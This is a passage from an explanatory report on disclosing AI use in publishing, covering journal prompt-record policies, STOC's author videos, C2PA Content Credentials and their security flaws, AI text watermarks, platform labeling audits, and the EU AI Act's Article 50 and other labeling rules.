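Several of these apply to published prompts. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can act on it, and the public may become more cynical if bad practice continues after exposure. Too much information can hide the important part, whether or not anyone intends it. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and people can see a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford describe engineers who had complete access to their image-recognition software but still could not say precisely where its errors arose.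 Similarly, Petrie's log would show that the chatbot got the nitrate trend wrong, but not why.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, which is close to Bovens's requirement of a forum.

Ananny and Crawford accept that outsiders may need to see a program's code to hold anyone accountable, but argue that seeing it is not enough. The Bellingham investigation fits this view, since it required a reporter and a city government as well as the chat logs. Ahmetoglu and colleagues conclude that institutions should not treat AI statements as a tick-box requirement.

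### Keeping records until someone asks

Some journals ask authors for a short statement and keep the option of asking for more. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, the medical editors' rules that Lloyd found too loose, sets out the minimum. Authors use the cover letter and, where appropriate, the paper to describe how they used AI. The rules for authors don't mention prompts. Humans are responsible for everything they submit, and a journal may in some circumstances treat nondisclosure as misconduct.

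Under American Family Physician's *Guidance for Authors on Disclosing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, authors give each tool's name, version, developer and dates of use, describe how they used it, and accept full responsibility. They don't publish their prompts, but the journal "reserves the right to request" them, so it tells authors to keep everything from their work with the model. It suggests that they work in a single chat and then ask the chatbot to summarize how they used it. The Online Learning Consortium also advises authors to log their prompts at every stage of a project.

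Sharing records only on request avoids some of the problems that critics of full publication raise. Readers don't have to dig through long logs, authors can keep their rough drafts private, and an editor examines a record only when there is a reason to. Authors who know that an editor may ask for their records also have a reason to describe their work accurately.

The drawback is that an editor needs a reason to ask for the log. If Petrie sent her article to a journal with a note that she had used a chatbot for drafting, the editor would find the figures correct and probably never request it. Under the guidance, the journal will reject papers with invented references, but there is no specific penalty for authors who have deleted their chats. Authors also hold the records and could alter them before an editor asks, and a chatbot's summary of its own use may be wrong. Readers might be more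 suspicious than the editor, but the guidance gives them no right to request anything. Petrie's residents are in a stronger position because a public-records law lets them request the log themselves.

### Showing that the author understands the work

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) argues that authors must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of a paper, and that no description of their AI use, however accurate, can establish this. Suppose a researcher uses a model to collect possible references. Mirończuk classes this as routine delegation if the researcher then assesses each source independently, but as cognitive delegation, which needs careful checking, if the researcher relies on the model's output to decide which sources count. The disclosure "We used AI to search the literature" would be true in both cases.

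Mirończuk cites Levy, who argues that in very large collaborations, often no one person can answer for the whole paper. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and it existed in science long before chatbots. Mirończuk proposes that contributors answer for the claims in their own parts.

To find out whether they can, Mirończuk suggests questioning them live, without help from a model, about their evidence, assumptions and methods. A single conversation should not settle the matter, and nobody has tested how well or fairly the approach works. Mirończuk also considers a signed statement that an author followed good practice, but concedes that someone who would lie about using a tool could also lie in the statement.

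STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a version of this for its 2027 meeting. The organizers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. They worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Submissions now carry the authors' names, because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work," and each author may submit at most five papers. The organizers post every paper publicly, partly to discourage unfinished drafts and partly so reviewers can use AI on the papers without breaching confidentiality.

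Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and editing, but a listed author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos stay private, so members of the public who read the papers can't judge the explanations.

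STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If every paper has a video, the videos total between 555 and 833 hours. The 99 program committee members could divide them up and watch each one once in about six to eight hours per member, which is far more realistic than reading the logs of 1,665 projects.

A talk is harder to fake than a sentence accepting responsibility. But an author could still rehearse an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is true. Live questions at the conference would test understanding better, though by then the committee will have chosen the papers. The video may also worsen the bias that worries Hosseini and colleagues, since reviewers will see the authors' names and hear one of them speak English for 20 minutes.

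STOC has also kept disclosure, and its organizers expect everyone to say fully how they used AI. They suggest an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if it says that the authors used none. The call for papers exempts minor copyediting, much as Hosseini and colleagues would. Reviewers must also describe their AI use. The methodology paragraph could make the video more useful, because a reviewer who reads that a model found the central step of a proof will know which part of the talk to watch closely.

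FOCS, another leading conference in the field, has not decided what to do. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are surveying researchers until January 4, 2027 about possible changes to its review process and format (*FOCS community survey*).

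## The case for signed records made by the software

Authors who log their AI use can edit the log before anyone asks to see it, and those who write a disclosure from memory will probably get some of it wrong. Supporters of signed records want the tools to keep the record instead. The image generator, camera or word processor would record what it did at the time and add a digital signature, so that any later change could be detected. Authors would not have to remember which tools they used.

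The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that the coalition now has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates. Andrew Jenks, its executive chair, told the Post that people need to be able to see how something was made and with which tools.

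### How a Content Credential works

C2PA calls its signed record a Content Credential. Its white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 30, 2026) explains how to use one for AI material and follows version 2.4 of the technical specification.

To record how it made a picture, an image generator first writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as its time of creation or the name of the tool. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard kinds. Every record must contain at least a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding.

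The hard binding ties the record to the file. The generator computes a hash of the file's bytes and stores it as an assertion. It skips the bytes where the record will sit, because inserting the record would otherwise change the hash. An example in the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, skips 51,179 bytes near the start of the file.

The generator then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a secret key. This one signature protects the whole record. If someone changes a word in an assertion, it no longer matches its hash, and if they also update the hash, the signature fails.

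Most programs embed the finished record in the file, but they can also keep it in a separate "sidecar" file. A validator, an app or website that checks credentials, repeats the hash calculations and tests the signature. It also looks up the signer's certificate, a kind of digital ID that web browsers also use to recognize a bank's website. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates for Content Credentials.

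When someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one. The earlier version becomes an "ingredient" of the new one. A picture that passes through three such programs can carry a history of all three.

### What the record can contain about AI

For a new AI image, the "created" action must give the time, the software and a source type. The source type is a code from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The code `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model made the whole image. Other codes cover photographs retouched by AI and changes a person made by hand. The record can separate the AI's work from the person's, which a single score on the REAL scale cannot do.

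An optional assertion called `ai-disclosure` adds information about the model. It must state the type of model, and may also give the model's name and web address, the scientific field of the content, and the level of human oversight. In C2PA's example the oversight level is "prompt_guided", which suggests that a person steered the model through prompts. Software can only fill in this field from what it can observe. It can record that Petrie typed a prompt, but not that she later went through a 38-page PDF to check the nitrate figures.

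A signed record can include marked regions that show which parts of a file the AI changed. C2PA's examples include a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle where an AI tool removed a tree from a photograph, three paragraphs of a PDF that an AI wrote, and a speaker's face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video. If an editing tool doesn't work in clearly defined regions, it can leave out the markings and the record is still valid.

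Recording which regions of an image were edited matters because a true statement about AI can mislead. If someone uses AI to remove a trash can from a genuine photograph of a flooded street, a platform that reads the credential and displays only "AI" would make the flood look fake. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) use the term "reversal" for attacks that exploit this sort of confusion to make real material appear synthetic or synthetic material appear real. They recommend that verification sites show where the edits are.

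The most complete entry is the generation recipe, which contains the prompts, reference images, seed and settings used to make a picture. The software stores each as an ingredient labeled `inputTo` to show that it went into the model.

### A picture for the water-quality article

Petrie now wants an illustration for her article. She types "A glass of clear tap water on a sunny kitchen table, reassuring mood" into an image generator that records everything the standard allows. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. A number called the seed determines the noise. The generator picks the seed 41207 and takes 50 steps. The record would contain the following.

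| Entry | Contents for Petrie's picture | Compulsory for a new AI image? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard binding | A hash of the image file, minus the record itself | Yes |
| Created action | Date and time, the tool's name and version, and the code for media made wholly by AI | Yes |
| AI disclosure | The model's type and name, and "prompt_guided" | No |
| Prompt | Her full sentence, as plain text | No |
| Settings | Seed 41207, 50 steps, and a "guidance scale" of 7.5, which controls how closely the model follows the prompt | No |

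If Petrie had also uploaded a photograph of the city's water tower as a style reference, the record would list it as another input. If the photograph had its own credential, the record would link to it.

A resident who opened the picture in a validator could read "reassuring mood." If Petrie later changed it to "neutral mood," the validator would report that someone had tampered with the record. A resident with access to the same model could also enter the prompt, seed and settings to check whether they produced a matching picture. The signed record is much stronger than the `ai-prompt-url` in Weekly's proposal for web pages, because the city could rewrite the linked page at any time.

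Suppose Petrie then brightens the image in an editing program. The program would add a second record, with an "opened" action that points back to the original and an "edited" action with the code for human edits.

### The recipe is optional

The standard does not require a generator to store the prompt. The white paper is guidance for developers, and in it C2PA describes the recipe as information that "can be useful." C2PA also warns that a prompt may contain personal information, so software should have the prompt writer's consent and comply with privacy rules. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain data goes into the record.

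The Washington chat logs support this warning. If Bellingham had saved its sympathetic ChatGPT reply as a PDF with a full recipe, everyone who received the file would also have received the resident's email about unaffordable utilities. The human rights group WITNESS worries that even records without prompts might reveal who made a recording (Masnick, 2026, *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*).

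Products on the market record much less than the standard allows. C2PA's examples feature software from an invented company, Fabrikam. Adobe's list of what its Firefly image generator records automatically includes the issuer, the date, the app, the AI tool, the general actions and, for some pictures, a thumbnail, but not the prompt or seed. Adobe's advertising software, according to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio*, records the system and model, whether the AI generated or edited the picture, the time, and an identifier for each use. The credentials that Anthropic attaches to Claude's image files show only that Claude was involved. None of these records would include the word "reassuring".

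On the five-level scale, these records come closest to level three, since they identify the tool but include little about the task. They are reliable at that level because the software attaches them automatically. But authors can choose to publish more detailed signed records only if the toolmaker supports them. Petrie can't publish a signed recipe if her image generator doesn't make one, even if she wants to.

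She could type the prompt into the record herself if her software had a box for it, but that entry would have a weaker status. C2PA distinguishes "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which the software only passes along. The Content Authenticity Initiative advises developers to treat anything a person types as gathered, and its software kit treats everything except the hard binding as gathered by default. A signed record may therefore include self-declarations, but the signature shows only that nobody has altered them since signing.

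### What a signature proves

If the signer has kept the key secret, a valid signature proves that the signer signed this claim and that nobody has since changed the assertions or the parts of the file that the hash covers. It does not prove that any assertion is true.

C2PA itself says that a validator checks whether the information is well formed, whether anyone has tampered with it and whether the signer is on a trusted list. The validator does not check whether the information is true, and C2PA says the history "is not always complete." *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks, therefore goes too far when it says the cryptography assures that the signed information is accurate. Young and colleagues put it better when they write that trust in the content depends on how far people trust the signer.

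*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also points out that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If Petrie generated 30 pictures and published the most soothing one, the record would omit the other 29. Glickman's worry about researchers who report only their most attractive result applies here. Petrie could also take a screenshot of an AI picture and open it in a second program, whose record would then start with the screenshot.

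Cameras raise a similar problem. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. The signature was genuine, but anyone who took it to mean that the camera had photographed a real scene would have been wrong.

Who signs the record also limits its use for accountability. Adobe Inc. issues the record on a Firefly picture, and it can answer for whether its software made the image but not for why a city wanted a reassuring picture of its water. The default record doesn't name the person who could explain that.

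### Flaws in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one at the US National Security Agency, carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested widely used validators. In April 2026, they concluded that the system fails to meet its own security goals.

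Their most serious finding concerns stolen or misused keys. When a key is compromised, the authority that issued the certificate should revoke it, as Nikon did with its camera's certificate in November 2025. But C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Months after Nikon's revocation, one Adobe tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Verifieddit, another tool, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

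The team also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without detection. They changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location. This worked because the phone had put the location data in an "exclusion range," a part of the file that the hash does not cover. C2PA allows such ranges so that people can remove private details later.

Records can also expire. Golaszewski and colleagues include an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's remedy is a timestamp from a trusted service, which software can add at any time before the certificate expires. According to the specification, a record with a timestamp can be validated indefinitely, but someone has to remember to add the timestamp.

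These flaws would affect a recipe less than a location. Petrie's prompt would be inside the signed record and not in an exclusion range, so changing it would break the signature. But someone with a stolen key could sign a new record with an invented prompt, and a validator that skipped the revocation check would approve it.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, on which the white paper is based, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does have a conformance program that certifies products and publishes a list of them, but the critics say certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, with no inspection of the code.

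### What happens on social media

Even a reliable record is useless if it is removed before viewers can see it. In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential with the phrase "Created using Generative AI." The newspaper posted the clip on eight social platforms, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see.

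Files can lose their records as early as the download. A writer for The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its credential when downloaded with the site's button but lost it when saved with a right-click and "Save as."

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content at all. A platform can read the record, add a label and then discard the record, or read it and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. In its first audit, over three weeks in 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them, or about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

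A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled the most, at 67%. YouTube labeled roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

IPTC, whose vocabulary the records use, traced many of the misses to mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google both put the source type inside a C2PA record, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta's AI puts the same vocabulary in ordinary photo metadata, with no signature, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Instagram appeared to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's more complex records. OpenAI's format matched what LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube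 could read, and all three labeled every image and video from its models.

The failures therefore seem fixable, and IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks platforms have the talent and lack only the will. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). But these audits only tested for a label, so a platform could score 100% with a two-word notice and still strip out the recipe, the marked regions and everything else that distinguishes a process disclosure from an AI label. Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download or explore the complete record.

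### When the record is missing

Records are easily lost, so a file without one could have come from any source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent." Someone who wants to hide AI use can delete the record.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* concludes that, to discourage people from deleting records, readers and platforms would have to treat a missing record as suspicious. That would be fair only if genuine photographs and human writing had records too, and every site could preserve them. Lloyd ran into the same difficulty with journals, and wanted authors who used no AI to say so.

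Some public bodies have started by signing their genuine material. The UK government announced in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, that it was trying out credentials on some of its own material. 小寺's *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), a Japanese news report on a media provenance summit in Tokyo that month, reports that people once hoped C2PA would help them spot fakes, but fakes have become so good that broadcasters now concentrate on proving that real footage is real. The broadcasters still have to measure how often credentials survive their own production systems.

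Toolmakers can also add an invisible watermark. In an image, it makes small changes to the picture that software can detect, and it can survive a screenshot. It holds much less information than a signed record. Young and colleagues recommend using both, with the watermark as a reference number. If a platform strips the record from Petrie's picture, a validator could read the number in the pixels and fetch a stored copy. Adobe already keeps copies of some credentials online and offers a tool that recovers them.

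In May 2026 OpenAI also began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images alongside Content Credentials, and it opened a public website where anyone can upload an image and check for either mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also reports that the site has handled audio since July and that the company began extending its marking to text in the EU in October. At its launch the site recognized only material from OpenAI's own tools. If it finds no mark, it gives no verdict, because someone may have removed the marks.

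A resident could learn from such a site that Petrie's picture came from OpenAI, and perhaps read the credential. The watermark alone would reveal nothing about the prompt.

### Watermarks in text

Signed records work better for images than for prose. C2PA can attach them to PDFs and, since version 2.3 in December 2025, to plain text files. But if someone copies three paragraphs from a newsletter into an email, the record stays with the original file. A watermark in the choice of words would be copied with the text.

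Anthropic announced such a watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, and applies it worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It changes how a language model randomly picks each word. After "The weather today was cold and," either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the model would normally use a random number to choose. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words in a passage match the ones Claude would have chosen.

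A simplified calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a passage has 20 places where two words would do equally well. If Claude wrote it, all 20 words match the key. A person writing without Claude would match about 10 by luck, and would match all 20 about once in a million tries. If Petrie rewrites half of Claude's passage, about 15 words might still match. A person writing without Claude would do that well roughly once in 48 tries, so the match is weak evidence. In a text ten times as long, also half rewritten, about 150 of 200 words would match, and a person writing without Claude would match that many less than once in a billion tries.

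Some passages leave few choices of wording. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code has the same problem, as does proofreading, where nearly all the words are the person's own. Petrie's article would be a hard case because it is about 300 words long, full of figures, and partly rewritten.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older Claude models also may not reliably produce the watermark if a developer changes certain settings that control how random the output is.

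A detected watermark means only that Claude was probably involved. It cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited a human draft, and Claude's translation of an article written entirely by a person has one too. The watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the conversation. This protects users, as Anthropic says, but it also means that a resident could never use the watermark to identify Petrie or learn about her prompt or the nitrate error she corrected. An honest sentence at the foot of the article would give residents more information.

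A watermark detector needs the key, so Anthropic decides who can use it. Pangram and similar detectors don't need the key because they look for phrasing that is common in AI text. Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking its credentials on files, but its text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers, plus some businesses. A reporter like Sanford could apply for access, but most of Petrie's readers could not.

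## The case for required labels: laws and platform rules

Anthropic added a watermark to Claude's text to comply with EU law, and OpenAI began extending its marks to text in the EU two months after the law took effect. People who want compulsory disclosure can cite both as evidence that companies act when they have to. When disclosure is optional, publishers with something to hide can choose not to disclose it.

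David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told the publication Indicator that its second audit of AI labels on social media showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously."

In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) oppose a general labeling mandate. They consider most AI output beneficial and harmless, so they argue that a mandate would mostly burden people who deceive nobody. European lawmakers chose a compromise that requires AI companies to put hidden marks on nearly everything their systems produce, but requires only some publishers to tell readers that they used AI.

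### Marks for software, labels for people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them professionally. OpenAI is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a poster with OpenAI's image generator is a deployer. Someone who posts an AI picture for fun is neither, so the article does not require them to label it.

Providers must mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Signed C2PA records are one way to comply. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), translations, source code and short outputs are also exempt.

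Deployers must label deepfakes and any AI-written or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

A hidden mark doesn't count as a label, because readers can't see it. The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, published guidelines on July 20 under which people must be able to notice the label by the time they first encounter the content. A sentence in the terms of use or behind layers of menus is not enough.

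Suppose Joan Petrie's city were in Ireland, where these rules apply. Her illustration is a realistic picture of a glass of clear tap water on a sunny kitchen table. The glass doesn't exist, but the Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to cover things that could plausibly exist. Whether a picture falsely appears authentic depends on its realism, its message, where it appears and what the audience expects. Residents who see the picture beside an article about their own water could easily take it for a photograph of that water, so the city should probably label it. Satire and art get a lighter rule, but a deepfake that is both creative and informative counts as informative.

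Petrie's article is also within the law's scope. A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. Matters of public interest can be local, and the Commission's list of them includes public services, public health and environmental protection. One of its examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

The Washington state chat logs contain AI writing that this law would not cover. The Everett mayor's letter to a member of Congress and Bellingham's sympathetic reply about utility bills were both written to particular people, and the Commission does not treat such correspondence as published.

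### The exception for reviewed text

The city would not have to label Petrie's article if somebody had reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organization held editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission defines review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, who must at least check the facts. Correcting spelling and grammar doesn't count, nor does having an editorial policy, approving an article after a glance, or having a second AI system do the review. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

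Petrie's review would probably qualify for the exception. She compared the draft with the city's report, caught the nitrate error and rewrote the opening. She may not be an expert in water chemistry, but she knew enough to read the table that the chatbot had misread. If she had only fixed the commas, the city would have needed to label the article. It would also need to do so if a colleague later asked a chatbot to rewrite the approved article, because any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exception.

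Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission thinks the responsible party's name and contact details should be easy for the public to find, for instance in a website's legal information or a printed newsletter's list of staff.

Oddly, residents reading Petrie's page would learn that AI made the picture of the glass of water, but not that it drafted the 300 words beside it, because the exception covers only text. Many of the American newspaper articles that Pangram flagged would also need no label under the EU rule if an editor had checked them properly, but a detector can't show whether anyone did.

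For text, the EU has adopted something close to Staiman's position that having a responsible person matters more than describing the tools. Both approaches have the same weakness, since nobody learns that Petrie asked for a reassuring tone. But the EU version is stricter than a signed promise because it defines the checking and lets officials investigate.

The Code of Practice that accompanies the law requires publishers outside the regulated media who sign it to have a review policy and name whoever is responsible, but it doesn't require them to document individual reviews. An inspector in Petrie's city might find the policy and have only Petrie's word that she followed it. Her marked-up draft would be much better evidence, so a careful publisher has a reason to keep a full record even though it never has to publish one.

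### Dates, fines and inspectors

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks, but it did not delay the duty to label. Deepfakes made before August 2 need no label. For text, the date of publication counts, so an unreviewed article that a chatbot wrote in July needs a label if it is published in September.

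The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a design studio with a turnover of €2 million would owe at most €60,000. EU institutions can owe up to €750,000, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so Petrie's city might owe nothing. Some Chinese media reported a 7% maximum, which 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) corrects. The 7% rate applies to practices the AI Act bans.

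National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the Commission's AI Office handles some systems. Anyone who believes a publisher has broken the rule can complain to them. These authorities are a forum in Bovens's sense, and a reader who suspects an article can start the process without a reporter's help. But the complaint has to be about a missing mark, a missing label or a review that never happened, so the authority has no reason under Article 50 to ask why a city wanted to reassure its residents.

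Enforcement has barely begun. According to 凤凰网, the first fully established national AI enforcement office opened in Poland on October 28, with powers to inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them. Officials are still writing the common technical standards for the marks that every provider has had to use since December 2.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on June 10, 2026, turns the law into steps that companies can follow. It has one section for providers and one for deployers. Signing is voluntary, but complying with Article 50 is mandatory.

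Providers who sign agree to mark images, audio, video and documents in two ways, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no mark. Petrie's article is long enough to need a watermark, unless she retypes it from scratch. Signatories also offer a way to check for their marks, usually free, though they may limit the plain-text checker to experts because its results are less reliable.

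Deployers who sign agree to show a label whose main element is the letters "AI." They can design their own or use a free EU icon, which comes in three versions: "AI" with "generated," "AI" with "modified," and a basic "AI" to which they can add more information. In user tests, people found the versions with a word beside the letters clearer. For text, the label can go near the headline, and a publisher may label only the part that AI wrote.

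The Code encourages more detail than this but does not require it. Providers may record the system's name, the company, the time, the model version and the kind of edit the AI made, such as removing an object. Deployers may explain what the AI changed, for example that it altered a face. A task force is to work on an interactive layer behind the icon that would show this sort of information.

Under the Code, providers can keep logs of outputs as an extra safeguard, but this creates no general commitment to "log, monitor, or retain prompts." The Code also requires providers to leave privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the richer metadata. This protects people's personal details, and it also lets a city that asked for "reassuring" content keep that instruction private.

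According to Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code adequate on July 8 and 9. Signing is therefore a recognized way to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce their fines. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods work and can expect more questions. The Commission suggests they compare their measures with the Code's point by point.

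About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. By November 18, the European Commission's (2026) regularly updated list had 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Midjourney, xAI and Adobe (a founder of C2PA) are not on the list, but the law still applies to them.

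The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and many small agencies and Greek and Lithuanian news sites. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft did not sign that section. These companies' customers publish far more AI content than the companies do, and a provider's signature does not commit its customers to label anything, so the missing signatures matter less than they may seem to.

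### Rules in other places

Several other governments have adopted label rules, some of which put the duty on the toolmaker, some on the person who posts and some on the platform. The UK has no general duty to label AI content, according to RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*. The table lists the main laws and platform rules. "Hidden" details are ones that software can read but viewers don't normally see.

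| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Required detail beyond the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and professional users | Nearly all AI output (marks); deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text (labels) | None |
| China | AI services, platforms and people who post | AI-made text, images, audio and video | Hidden: the service's name or code and a content number |
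| India | AI services, large platforms and people who post on them | Realistic AI images, audio and video | Hidden: an identifier, where feasible |
| New York | Advertisers | An AI-made performer in an ad | None |
| California | Makers of AI systems with over a million monthly users | AI-made images, audio and video | Hidden: the maker, system, version, time and an identifier |
| YouTube | The uploader | Realistic altered or synthetic scenes | None |
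| Meta | The uploader, alongside Meta's own detection | Photorealistic video and realistic audio | None |
| TikTok | The uploader | Realistic AI images, audio and video | None |
| Google Ads | Election advertisers | Synthetic but realistic people or events | None |

None of the nine requires anyone to publish a prompt, or to submit one to a regulator or platform. Most stop at level two of the five-level scale, the AI label. California's law comes closest to level three because the hidden record must identify the system and its version, but the record doesn't cover the task. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter goes further than any of them by making creators describe how they use AI.

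China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI services, platforms and users. AI services must add both a visible label and hidden metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers what they find, and they must label a post as suspected AI content if it only shows signs of AI. People who post AI content must declare it. A user can ask a service for a version without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months. The log gives officials someone to question about an unlabeled video, which Article 50 doesn't do, but viewers don't see the log.

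India's October 2025 draft rules required a label that covered 10% of the content, according to afaqs!'s *In 2026, call it what it is* (2026). The final rules of February 2026 kept the label requirement but dropped the 10% figure. Large platforms must also ask users whether a post is AI-made and take technical steps to check the answer, whereas most voluntary declarations are not checked this way.

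New York's law, signed in December 2025, is the narrowest. It applies to ads that contain a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-made figure that viewers would take for a human actor, and only if the advertiser knows about it. Penalties are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. The law would not cover Petrie's article or picture.

California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers timed to start on the same day as Article 50, puts the main duty on toolmakers, who must offer users a visible label, build the hidden record into every file and provide a free checker. From 2027, large platforms will also have to tell users when a file contains such a record, and they may not knowingly remove it. These platform rules would have changed the result of The Washington Post's test with the Sora video.

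Article 50 has no equivalent rule. Reed Smith explains that a platform that only hosts other people's AI content isn't a deployer, even if it displays labels. The Code merely encourages signatories who run platforms to preserve metadata. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and prominently marking deepfakes is one measure they can choose.

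### What platforms require of their users

YouTube, Meta and TikTok all require uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, but they label it differently. Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)* compared the platforms in 2025. Meta showed "AI Info" under the user's name for wholly AI-made posts but put it in a menu for posts that AI had only enhanced. YouTube usually put "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, but placed it on the player for sensitive topics. TikTok put "AI-generated" on the post. All three could remove undisclosed content, and YouTube could also suspend a creator from its ad revenue-sharing program.

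These rules cover content that viewers might mistake for real footage. YouTube exempts creators who use AI for scripts, ideas or captions. If Petrie read out the chatbot's first draft on camera, including the false claim about nitrate, she would not have to disclose it, because the video would show a real person speaking. An AI-generated likeness of her reading a script would need a label even if she had written every word. The platform rules therefore address impersonation well but don't require creators to disclose whether AI did the thinking behind a video.

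Since June 1, 2026, Meta has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labeled images and video made with generative AI, and advertisers can't opt out, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Undisclosed AI content has become a leading reason Meta rejects ads. On July 9, Google added a panel called "How this ad was made" to ads on Search, YouTube and Discover. Google already required election advertisers to disclose synthetic people and events.

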